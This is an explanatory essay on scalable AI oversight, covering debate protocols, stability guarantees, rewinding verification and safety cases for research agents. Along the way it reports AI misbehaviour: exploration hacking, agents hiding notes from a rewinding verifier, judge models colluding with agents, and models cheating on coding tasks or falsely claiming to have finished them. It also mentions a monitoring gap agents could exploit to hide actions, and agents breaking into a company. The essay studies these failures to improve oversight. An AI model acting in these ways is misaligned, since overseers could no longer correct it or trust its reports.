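Cryptography provides a real example. If a number is the product of two large primes, a quick test can show that it is not prime without revealing its factors. Suppose Alice claims that such a number is prime. She divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Both debaters can run the test and see that she is wrong. But to point to a false subclaim, Bob would have to find a factor, and nobody knows a feasible way to do that.

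### Prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He is the estimator and only has to say how likely each subclaim is, while Alice, the prover, has to show that his estimates are wrong. The procedure, which dates from 2025, works as follows:

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is. A random draw from Bob's probability decides Alice's first reward, which she gets if the draw matches her answer.
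2. Alice bets that Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She also splits the claim into subclaims, and a rule known to everyone determines the answer to the claim from the answers to the subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability to each combination of answers to the subclaims.
4. A random draw from these probabilities, put through the rule, settles Alice's bet.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with Bob's probability for it.
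6. At the bottom of the tree, the human-judgment oracle answers the last question and settles the last bet.

The bets test whether Bob's probabilities are consistent. If Bob gives the main claim 30% but his probabilities for the subclaims imply 80%, Alice can bet that 30% was too low and gain 0.5 of the stake on average. Bob could avoid this by giving false probabilities that are consistent at every level, but the oracle's answer would expose him at the end. The stakes rise at each level so that Alice's final winnings outweigh her earlier losses.

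In the example with 1,000 subclaims, Bob can now defeat Alice by stating his uncertainty honestly. He says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so he gives each a 99.9% chance of being true. This fits his view that the main claim is false. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is almost certainly true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.001, and she can win very little by betting against it.

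#### Stability

The same estimates would also hurt an honest Alice whose 1,000 subclaims were all true. Bob would again be off by only 0.001 on each, although he was completely wrong about the main claim. The procedure can't distinguish these cases, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantee success for a true claim only if the argument is stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, at every step, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most *ρε*.

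Their example is a drug that two thirds of studies support, where the rule is to follow the majority. A quarter of the supporting studies have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion. If someone picks that quarter at random, each supporting study is wrong with probability 1/4 and the conclusion is always wrong, so *ρ* is 4. In a proof with 1,000 necessary steps, one error is enough. If someone picks the wrong step at random, each step is wrong with probability 1/1,000 and the conclusion is always wrong, so *ρ* is 1,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future procedures could require machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use debate only for looser evidence.

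#### The two guarantees

Let *d* be the number of levels in the argument.

*Completeness* concerns true arguments. If Alice can correctly answer the main question and every subclaim, and the argument is stable, then whatever Bob does, her average payoff is at least

1 / *ρ*^(*d*+1)

*Soundness* concerns false ones and doesn't require stability. For any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that limits her average payoff to at most

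(share of questions she answers correctly) / *ρ*^(*d*+1) + *η*

where *η* is a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more.

With *ρ* = 4 and three levels, an honest Alice earns at least 1/256, or about 0.004. If she answers only half the questions correctly, Bob can limit her earnings to about 0.002 plus the margin. The difference is small, so *η* has to be much smaller. The limit on Bob's work grows as 1/*η*² and exponentially with the number of subclaims per level. In practice, Alice would have to arrange 1,000 subclaims in several levels with a few branches each, instead of listing them all at once.

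Instability raises the overseer's false-alarm rate but does not change its detection rate. Alice loses when she makes a true but unstable argument, so she has a reason to look for a stable one. If no stable argument exists, the overseer rejects the claim even though both debaters know it is true.

Soundness holds only on average over many questions, so it doesn't rule out a mistake about one particular report. It also guarantees only that a good strategy for Bob exists. The proof constructs this strategy with an algorithm that needs the true answers at each step, so nobody could run it. Developers have to hope that training finds a strategy as good.

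An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers found and fixed the error, then joined the paper. A mathematical guarantee for an overseer can contain mistakes, so somebody has to check it too.

### A guarantee for every question

Li and colleagues use the same notion of stability in a simpler procedure. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in those answers. If it is too sensitive, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues from there.

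Suppose Alice claims that most papers in a field support an assumption, and she counts two thirds of them as supporting it. If she is wrong about the majority, she must be wrong about at least a quarter of the papers she counted as supporting it. Bob therefore has at least a one in four chance of finding a false subclaim by picking one of those papers at random. But if she counts only 50 of 99 papers as supporting the assumption, one mistake could reverse the result, and Bob can reject the argument as too sensitive to errors.

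In general, each debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/*ρ*^*d*, where *d* is the number of levels of subclaims. If *ρ* is 4 and each claim splits into 99 subclaims at each of three levels, this probability is at least 1 in 64, so 191 debates catch a false claim at least 95% of the time. Checking every subclaim at the bottom level would take about 970,000 judgments.

This guarantee holds for each question, not just on average. Honesty is also the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, which should make training easier.

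Li and colleagues also prove that no procedure can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box, assuming nothing about how people judge. If every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least 4, a checker needs at least 58 judgments to be right 95% of the time.

The result of the 191 debates depends on the oracle being right. If the oracle never errs, an honest Alice wins every debate, so one loss is enough reason to reject her claim. If it wrongly rules against her in 1% of debates, and these errors are independent, she wins all 191 only 15% of the time.

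### How much must the judge read?

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits (yes-or-no symbols) a judge has to read from the question and the transcript. They find that the problems efficient debate can decide are exactly those for which this number grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. (Strictly, this is a slightly larger class than PSPACE, called PSPACE/poly.)

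They also limit how much the judge needs to read to at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits if a circuit of *s* simple logic gates can compute the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob gives the location of one he says is wrong. The judge reads that location, the gate's output and its two inputs. The limit is 20 + 3 = 23 bits for a circuit with about a million gates, and 33 bits for one with about a billion.

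These numbers are encouraging about how long debates need to be, but they are not estimates of human effort. Looking up a logic gate's output takes a moment, while a single "yes" from the human-judgment oracle may require a day's work on a difficult paragraph. The theorem also again assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the faulty gate.

### Can one untrusted system replace two debaters?

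Every guarantee against false claims so far relies on an honest opponent. If both debaters are copies of the research agent and act to get the report accepted, Bob may never object. Classical results in computer science show that a weak verifier can check a powerful but untrusted prover without an opponent. But those results require a precise description of the computation and can fail when the computation depends on a black box such as human judgment.

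*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows how a verifier can check a computation with a single prover in two special cases. In the first, the oracle has a simple algebraic form, which human judgment is unlikely to have. In the second, the computation is robust, meaning that its output stays the same if a small share of the oracle's answers change. The paper also cites a proof that no such method can work for every computation, because if the output depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check them all.

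Suppose a conclusion rests on 100,000 judgments and would still hold if up to 1% of them were wrong. If the AI system reports a false conclusion, more than 1% of its reported answers must be wrong, so checking 299 of them at random has a 95% chance of finding an error. The system also has to prove that it carried out the rest of the computation correctly, and most of the work in Chen and colleagues' procedures goes into that proof.

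The system might still adjust its answers as it learns what the verifier is checking. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) prevent this in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* by saving the AI's state and restoring it before each question, so it never knows what else the verifier has asked. They tested the method on computations built from up to 67 million calls to a small image classifier, which stood in for human judgment. The verifier typically needed about 76 of those calls to limit the chance of accepting a false result to about one in a trillion. If these were simple random checks, the result must have been able to stay correct even if about 30% of the calls gave wrong answers, and few research reports are likely to be that robust.

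Rewinding also fails if the AI can store notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't restore. A research agent that works for a month with access to shared files could easily do this, so the laboratory would have to run the checks in a sealed environment.

### Learning how the judge decides

Theorems about optimal play usually assume that the debaters already know how the judge will rule. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that must learn this from the verdicts. It shows that opposing debaters can't learn the right answers in some cases where cooperating debaters would make only a fixed number of mistakes. A procedure can therefore have the right optimal strategy and still be a poor way to train.

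Wrong verdicts also do more damage than wrong labels do in ordinary learning. For any number *d* above 1, Lechner and colleagues construct tasks on which the best learner makes at most *d* mistakes when the judge is always right. If the judge is wrong in *k* rounds, every learner makes at least on the order of *dk* mistakes. With *d* = 10 and 100 wrong verdicts in 10,000 rounds, that is roughly 1,000 mistakes, or 10% of rounds, ignoring a constant factor. A system learning from ordinary labels that were wrong just as often could get its error rate close to 1%. These are worst cases, but they show that a low error rate in the judge doesn't guarantee a low error rate in the trained system.

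### What if the human checker makes mistakes?

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that earlier theorems define correctness by human judgment. In its own setup, each claim is true or false regardless of what people think, and a person who sometimes makes mistakes checks it by questioning a single AI system.

Two numbers describe each check. A false claim passes a correctly performed check with probability at most *q*, and the person performs the check correctly with probability at least *c*. Allowing for human error, a false claim then passes with probability at most

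*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

The person starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it by 1/*q̄* after each passed check. They reject the claim as soon as a check fails and accept it when the score reaches 1/*δ*. The chance of ever accepting a false claim is then at most *δ*, however the AI adapts its answers.

Suppose the research agent claims that 2,000 simulation runs all used the settings given in its report. A fault in the software that launched them would have affected at least 200 runs, but nobody knows which. Checking a random run therefore exposes a false claim at least 10% of the time, so *q* is 0.9. If the reviewer performs 90% of checks correctly, *q̄* is 1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.91. To limit the chance of accepting a false claim to 5%, the score must reach 20, which takes 32 passed checks.

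The table compares this with a more careful reviewer and with a stronger kind of check, assuming that the AI always answers adequately when the claim is true. The last column shows the guaranteed minimum chance, and the real chance may be higher.

| Chance that a correct check exposes a false claim | Checks performed correctly | Passes needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|---|
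| 10% | 90% | 32 | 3% |
| 10% | 99% | 29 | 75% |
| 50% | 90% | 6 | 53% |
| 50% | 99% | 5 | 95% |

Human error barely changes the number of checks needed, but it can make the guarantee that true claims are accepted almost useless, because each check is another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. A few strong checks are therefore much better than many weak ones.

This method bounds both of an overseer's error rates even if no one knows whether the claim is true, but someone has to justify *q* and *c*. In the example, *q* comes from knowing how the launch software works and from picking runs at random. For the claim that a training method makes models honest, no one has a complete list of things to check, so it is unclear where *q* would come from. The value of *c* also has to hold for whatever the AI says next, so an average from earlier reviews is not enough if the AI can steer the reviewer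 towards confusing cases.

### Which assumptions can researchers test?

| Assumption | What researchers can test without ground truth for the whole report | What they can't test |
|---|---|---|
| The oracle is accurate | Whether people agree with one another, and how well they do on small questions with known answers | Mistakes that everyone makes on small questions nobody can answer |
| The claim breaks into parts that people can judge and debaters can answer | Whether people accept the rule that connects the parts | Whether the debaters' answers to the parts are right |
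| The argument is stable | How sensitive the conclusion is, given the rule and the claimed answers | Whether the rule is a good account of the evidence |
| The debaters play optimally | Whether a new opponent can do better against them | Whether a better strategy exists that nobody has found |

Debate could help validation most in testing the oracle. No expert can judge the research agent's whole report, but experts may well know the answers to the small questions a debate ends with. A laboratory could then directly validate people's judgments on those questions.

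The required accuracy is high, though, because errors can grow by a factor of *ρ* at each level. With *ρ* = 4 and three levels, an error rate of 0.1% on the smallest questions allows an error rate of up to 6.4% for the conclusion. An error rate of 1% allows up to 64%, which provides no assurance.

Failures of decomposability are partly visible. If the debaters can't answer the subclaims, an honest Alice loses debates she should win, and the overseer rejects true claims. A bad rule for combining subclaims is more dangerous, because the theorems assume that correct answers to the parts give a correct answer to the whole. The overseer would accept the argument that used "robust" in two senses unless people noticed the shift in meaning when they approved the rule.

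Stability is the easiest of the four to test because Bob can calculate it from Alice's answers, even if they are false. The calculation requires an explicit rule for drawing the conclusion from those answers. Researchers seldom report how many of their experiments could be wrong before the conclusion fails, but an overseer could reject a report that omits this number. The overseer would still have to check whether the rule makes sense. For example, a majority of published papers may be a stable but poor basis for a conclusion if journals rarely publish negative results.

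Tests can only disprove optimal play. Researchers can hold Alice's strategy fixed, train several new opponents against her, and see whether any of them does better than Bob. This requires no answer key because the payoffs come from the debaters' own statements and the oracle's answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also suggest using Alice's average payoff to judge whether prover-estimator training has succeeded. A payoff below a known threshold means that something has gone wrong, but a payoff above it doesn't show that Alice is honest unless Bob is playing nearly as well as he could. Otherwise, she may be getting that payoff by lying in ways Bob hasn't learned to counter.

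## Can a safety case rest on an overseer that was never directly validated?

Even if every theorem about debate applied to the research agent, a laboratory deciding whether to use its report would also need measurements of how well people judge small questions and some limit on the damage a wrong acceptance could do. A safety case combines such material into a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and the aerospace and car industries now use them too.

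### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is often drawn as a diagram with three main parts. A claim is a statement the developer has to defend. Evidence is a test result, a proof or an expert survey. An argument is an explanation of why the evidence is enough to support the claim, or why several smaller claims together establish a larger one. The safety case also lists defeaters, which are possible facts that would undermine it if true.

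Suppose a laboratory claims that its overseer catches 95% of the research agent's serious errors, and its evidence is that the overseer caught 285 of 300 planted ones. To get from this evidence to the claim, the laboratory has to argue that the agent's own errors are no harder to find than planted errors. One defeater is that the agent builds the rest of its report around its mistakes, so that nothing in the report contradicts them. The safety case diagram doesn't strengthen the laboratory's argument, but it shows a visible gap if the argument is left out.

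Some safety cases don't need an overseer that can judge difficult work. A developer can argue that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, or that outside controls would prevent one. Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute wrote the first detailed sketch of a safety case for a system that could cause serious harm but that its developers trust not to cause it.

### The four claims of the debate-based sketch

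In their sketch, developers reset the research agent's sealed data centre after each run. A second copy of the system advises the developers but can't run code, and it would need a separate safety case. The case for the agent makes four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays the game well gives correct answers, apart from a small share of errors.
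3. That share stays below a stated limit while the agent is in use.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

Buhl and colleagues wrote the sketch in 2025 to identify missing evidence, so some of the evidence in the table would come from research they hoped someone would do.

| Claim | Evidence the case would offer | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent plays well | A proof that debaters with realistic computing power can play well; signs that more training brings little improvement | No way to rule out that the agent is avoiding better strategies; the box for other training failures is blank |
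| 2. Good play means correct answers | A proof that debate closely matches the process M; theoretical arguments and trial debates to show that M is right | The box for stability is blank; nobody knows how much human error is acceptable |
| 3. The error rate stays low | Continued training on debates about the agent's work | Developers have to show that they update the agent often enough |
| 4. The remaining errors are tolerable | An analysis of how the agent could do harm, and a calculation of how many bad actions it can take in one run | The sketch covers false research, but not malicious code or escape from the data centre |

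The overseer in this case is the debate procedure, and nobody checks its verdicts on the questions that matter against ground truth. In place of that check, the second claim uses a proof and a hypothesis about M, the exhaustive argument that nobody can run.

#### Has training left better strategies unexplored?

A model's reward can stop rising because the model has found the best strategy or because it has stopped exploring. Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training can't reinforce it. For example, a debater might never use an effective counterargument, to hide it from people. Its reward would then level off as if the debater had nothing left to learn.

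There are several proposals for detecting when a debater has missed or avoided better answers. Developers could train another model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring. They could also sample many answers from a model they trust and keep the one with the highest reward. If the best of 100 answers beats what the debater usually produces, the debater has missed or avoided something it should have found. Other proposals are to examine the model's internal workings, or to create models that hold back and test which techniques expose them. Developers could also keep one debater fixed and continue training its opponent.

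Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to turn any of these into a guarantee. They also say their view that exploration hacking is the main obstacle is mostly a hunch, which is why the box for other failures is blank. For instance, training might get stuck at a mediocre strategy, and they have no good evidence that it won't.

These checks compare only rewards, so they don't require an answer key, but they also can't show that true answers earn more reward than false ones. If judges reward a persuasive falsehood, a debater that has explored every strategy will be better at exploiting them.

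#### Are the human judgments good enough?

Buhl and colleagues would compare people's rulings in trial debates with known answers where those exist. For other questions, researchers can check whether the rulings look reasonable and whether judges fall for known biases, for instance by giving two groups the same small claim, worded neutrally for one and emotionally for the other. Judges may also have biases that nobody has thought to test for.

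The sketch leaves open how much systematic error is acceptable, which depends on how sensitive each argument is to small errors.

The safety case also has to cover the model that simulates human judges during training, because that model might misrepresent what people would say, perhaps in collusion with the agent. Buhl and colleagues would test the judge model's ability to deceive and plan, hoping to show that it is incapable of this. That will become harder to show as judge models improve.

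The missing evidence for stability is less serious for safety, because unstable arguments make the overseer lose useful work but don't lead it to accept false claims. Li and colleagues' later procedure might help provide that evidence for individual arguments.

### Why the setting has to tolerate errors

Since debate will miss some errors, the fourth claim limits what those errors can do. Buhl and colleagues assume a low-stakes setting, where a small number of decisions can cause only a small amount of damage. Let *L* be the most damage one decision can do, *k* the number of decisions between training updates, *T* the total number of decisions and *ε* the share of all decisions that are wrong in ways debate fails to correct. Ignoring constant factors, the total damage is then at most

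*Lk*√*T* + *LεT*

The first term covers mistakes that further training corrects, so it grows more slowly than the number of decisions. The second covers mistakes that go undetected in debate, which continue at the same rate. Suppose a bad decision wastes at most one hour, updates come every 10 decisions and *ε* is 1%. After 10,000 decisions, the two terms are 1,000 and 100 hours. After a million, each is 10,000 hours. If a single decision could do irreparable harm, *L* would be so large that the limit would be useless.

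The case also needs to show that the agent can't take enough bad actions in one run to sabotage its research. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 1% of them bad on average, and effective sabotage requires 30 bad actions. If the bad actions are independent, the chance of 30 or more in a run is below one in a million. But the average would also be 1% if the agent behaved perfectly in 99 runs out of every 100 and took only bad actions in the other, which would give it far more than the 30 it needs in that run.

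An average error rate is therefore not enough. Buhl and colleagues assume that, in the worst case, the remaining errors could be part of a coordinated plan. Their safeguards include training the agent during the run and resetting the data centre afterwards. A separately trained checker debates the finished paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. Repeating the debate helps less if the same blind spot affects every round.

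Where errors are tolerable, a laboratory can rely on an overseer whose detection rate it knows only roughly. Suppose the laboratory receives 100 reports a month, half of them wrong, and can defend only the claim that the overseer catches between 50% and 99% of the wrong ones. The laboratory will then accept between 0.5 and 25 wrong reports a month on average. If each one wastes a week of experiments, the laboratory can decide whether it could bear losing 25 weeks of work. If one wrong report could lead it to release a dangerous model, the same range is far too wide.

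Whether the sketch applies therefore depends on how people use the report as well as where the agent works. It applies to a report on how a program should store context, but not to one concluding that the next AI model is safe to release, even if the agent never leaves its data centre. In a high-stakes setting, both the third and fourth claims fail, because there may be no chance to correct the agent after its first serious mistake.

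As a partial remedy, Buhl and colleagues suggest running debates on many candidate actions before the agent takes any of them. They also hope that human judges will be least likely to miss the agent's most serious errors, so that the remaining errors do little harm. They don't think developers could turn the sketch into a strong safety case with 2025 techniques.

### When the errors are the ones that pass review

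Three of the sketch's four authors, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving, later examined the high-stakes case with Aleksandr Bowkis in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They consider a plan in which AI agents do much of the research on whether the next generation of agents is safe. People and agents then combine the results into an estimate of the probability that the next generation is not secretly pursuing its own aims. The paper argues that this estimate could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research are not trying to sabotage it.

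The problem comes from tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding how much a model's honesty in an artificial test reveals about its behaviour in use. Agents trained on human judgments of such tasks will learn the same flaws.

Human science has the same weakness. Most 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and it took experiments and a new theory to change their minds. But people might discover that a safety estimate was mistaken only after they had released a dangerous system.

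Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' errors to be harder to find than people's. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. The invented figures below show the effect for 1,000 reports with 200 errors, half of a kind reviewers usually catch and half of a kind they usually miss.

| | Errors reviewers catch 90% of the time | Errors reviewers catch 10% of the time | Errors caught | Errors missed |
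|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After training | 10 | 90 | 18 | 82 |

The agent improves, and its errors halve from 200 to 100. Reviewers now catch 18 errors instead of 100, a fall of 82%, which makes the improvement look larger than it is. The number they miss has fallen by only 18%, from 100 to 82. Their detection rate has dropped from 50% to 18%, although the reviewers haven't changed. A laboratory that used the old rate in its safety case would see 18 caught errors and infer that about 18 had been missed, when the real number is 82.

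Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. They cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished a task in 29% of samples. These figures show that current agents produce misleading work, but they don't show that reviewers miss it, and people can still catch many such errors fairly easily.

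The argument is mostly conceptual. The paper doesn't measure how often a safety estimate goes wrong in this way, but it proposes experiments that could. In one, a team tells an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team tries to find the errors with AI help. In another, agents predict sets of related events, which tests whether they can combine evidence that isn't independent.

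### Ten findings that share an assumption

Bowkis and colleagues think a safety estimate can be wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. They imagine ten papers that each offer evidence that the next agent is safe, but that all rely on the same theory of how models behave.

Suppose a laboratory starts with a 50% risk that the agent is unsafe, and each finding doubles the odds that it is safe. If the findings are independent, ten of them raise those odds from 1:1 to 1,024:1 (2¹⁰ = 1,024), and the risk falls to 1/1,025, about 0.1%.

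Now suppose all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and none of the findings tests it. If the assumption is true, the risk is 0.1% as before. If it is false, the findings reveal nothing and the risk is still 50%. The overall risk is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%

which is about 50 times the first answer.

| Number of findings | Risk if they are independent | Risk if they share the assumption |
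|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 7.7% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 5.0% |

More findings of the same kind cannot bring the risk below 5%, but testing the assumption can. If a good test raises the odds that the assumption is true from 9:1 to 90:1, the risk with ten findings falls to about 0.6%.

The overseer's reliability can be the shared assumption. If the same overseer accepted all ten findings, and there is a 10% chance that its acceptance of this kind of work is no evidence that the work is correct, the calculation is the same. A safety case that relies on an unvalidated overseer therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on the overseer's verdicts, because citing more research that the overseer approved can't make up for the lack of validation.

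Nobody will have a complete list of the assumptions that findings share. The agents that produce the findings may have the same training, and their reviewers may have the same biases. Assumptions can also fail suddenly. If a new agent learns to manipulate its own training, for example, every paper that assumed this could not happen loses its value at once.

One remedy is a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows how uncertainties depend on one another and gives each link a probability. Safety engineers already use these networks, but a network can include only the links its builders have noticed. An agent could instead pick out a few key papers, which would be easier to combine, but people would have to trust the agent's choice.

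Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent do a small number of new studies that capture what a large body of research has found. They would score these studies by whether another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. This would give people much less to check, but if the original papers share a false assumption, the new studies could still get a perfect score by reproducing the papers' conclusions.

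### The objection from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues, safety researchers at the University of York, think AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. They mainly criticize Joshua Clymer and colleagues' *Safety Cases* and Buhl and colleagues' *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). Both papers cite the use of safety cases in industries such as nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues reply that this record gives reason to expect success with AI only if developers also adopt the practices behind it.

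The practice they find most lacking in AI is building the safety case throughout a system's life. They think AI researchers mostly ask whether tests of a finished model reveal anything dangerous. Aerospace engineers also test their products, for example by studying how bird strikes affect propellers, but they argue that an aircraft is safe because of the decisions they made while designing and building it. Test flights without a crash would not be enough. A case written at the end risks becoming "paper safety", the engineers' term for a document that approves a decision someone has already made.

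They also found a published AI safety case that cited evidence for a claim without an argument connecting the two. For the planted errors, that would mean leaving out the step about whether they resemble the agent's own errors.

There are some good replies to this objection. *Safety cases for frontier AI* covers decisions to develop a system as well as decisions to deploy it, and it counts design and training as development. Anthropic, which published several sketches in 2024, said that they were not full safety cases and that a full one could run to hundreds of pages. The debate-based sketch, which Feakins and colleagues don't single out, is also less open to the objection because its main evidence concerns how developers train the agent, and the training continues while the agent is in use. However, it starts with an existing model and includes little about how the developer's organisation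 makes decisions.

AI researchers could add that a record of careful decisions doesn't show an overseer's error rates. Feakins and colleagues cite a training method that reduced a model's scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and suggest that a developer might accept the remainder as residual risk. But those figures include only the scheming that someone recognised. If the tests catch only one case in five, a measured rate of 1% means a true rate of 5%.

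### How other industries argue for what they cannot test

Engineers in other fields also have to defend reliability that they can't measure directly. Suppose a part must fail less than once in a billion hours. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three billion hours, or 340,000 years, without a failure. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take 340 years.

Feakins and colleagues describe how safety engineers instead identify the ways a system could cause harm and remove those they can. For the rest, they reduce the likelihood or severity of the harm and log the remaining hazards. A named person or organisation then accepts the risk that is left. In Britain, that risk has to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it further would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth.

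Many industries also set safety integrity levels, which specify how much a protective system must reduce a risk. More serious risks require higher levels. A laboratory could do the same for its overseer by requiring a far higher detection rate for reports on releasing a model than for reports on storing context. The laboratory would still need evidence that the overseer achieves those rates.

These methods work best when engineers understand how parts fail and can see when they have failed. A crash is obvious, and a propeller behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. But an overseer can accept a false report without anyone noticing, and the agent may learn from the overseer's verdicts how to get the next false report accepted. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many of safety engineering's quantitative methods to struggle with advanced AI.

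Engineers usually weigh the likelihood of harm against its severity, but Feakins and colleagues note that the severity of a catastrophe for all of humanity appears infinite. Even a tiny probability would then outweigh any cost. They think the rule about reasonable cost helps because applying it means judging whether a further precaution is worth its cost. To apply the rule to an overseer, though, a laboratory still has to estimate how much risk the precaution would remove.

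### What developers have committed to

According to Buhl and colleagues, Google DeepMind had committed by 2025 to producing safety cases for future systems that cross certain capability thresholds, and Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to similar documents. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches its "Critical" threshold, regardless of release plans. OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* extends risk assessment to some models that only its own staff use, where the risk is that a model gets around its oversight.

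OpenAI went further in *Towards Safety Cases for Frontier AI Training*, guidelines it published in September 2026 after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends checking training data for tasks that reward cheating, confining models to isolated environments, keeping records that agents can't alter, and monitoring agents live. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

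In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts whether the guidelines would be enough but thinks that following them fully would be a vast improvement. He also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. That body could supply some of the shared standards that Feakins and colleagues say advanced AI lacks.

By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases as an internal process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. During research, the company relies heavily on isolation because it can't yet fully trust a model's alignment to prevent harm. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to escape.

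A safety case based on containment is mainly an argument that outside controls would stop a system from doing harm. It is easier to defend than a claim about the system's honesty, because people can usually tell whether a model has reached the internet. But a perfectly contained research agent can still submit a false report, and containment provides no evidence about whether an overseer would reject it.

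#### Evidence about the monitors

OpenAI has tested its monitoring, the part of its approach that most resembles an overseer. In July 2026, it recreated a small set of situations in which one of its models had misbehaved and reran the model with a new monitoring system. The system caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and reviewers judged all the actions it missed to be low in severity.

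This is a useful test because the earlier incidents are known examples of misbehaviour. But they are known only because someone or something detected them, so the test provides little evidence about misbehaviour that nobody has noticed. Also, an action by a coding agent is usually easier to judge than the conclusion of a long research report.

A monitor also has to see what the agent does. In October, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide actions from monitoring (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. A detection rate measured only on the actions that reach the monitor would not account for actions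 hidden in this way.

It is unclear whether any developer has published a safety case that defends its overseer's error rates on work that nobody can check. Bodkin and colleagues knew of no leading company that uses a scalable oversight method in production, so there may be few such overseers to defend. OpenAI's test of its monitor is relevant evidence, but it covers a narrower and easier task.

The question could soon affect which systems companies build. At the end of November, OpenAI proposed that developers across the industry show their safeguards are sufficient before building more powerful systems, with the first threshold depending on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company wants to define common benchmarks partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model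 predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity could help developers agree on how capable a model is, but to show they can monitor it reliably, they would still need to know how often their monitors miss misbehaviour that nobody has found by other means.
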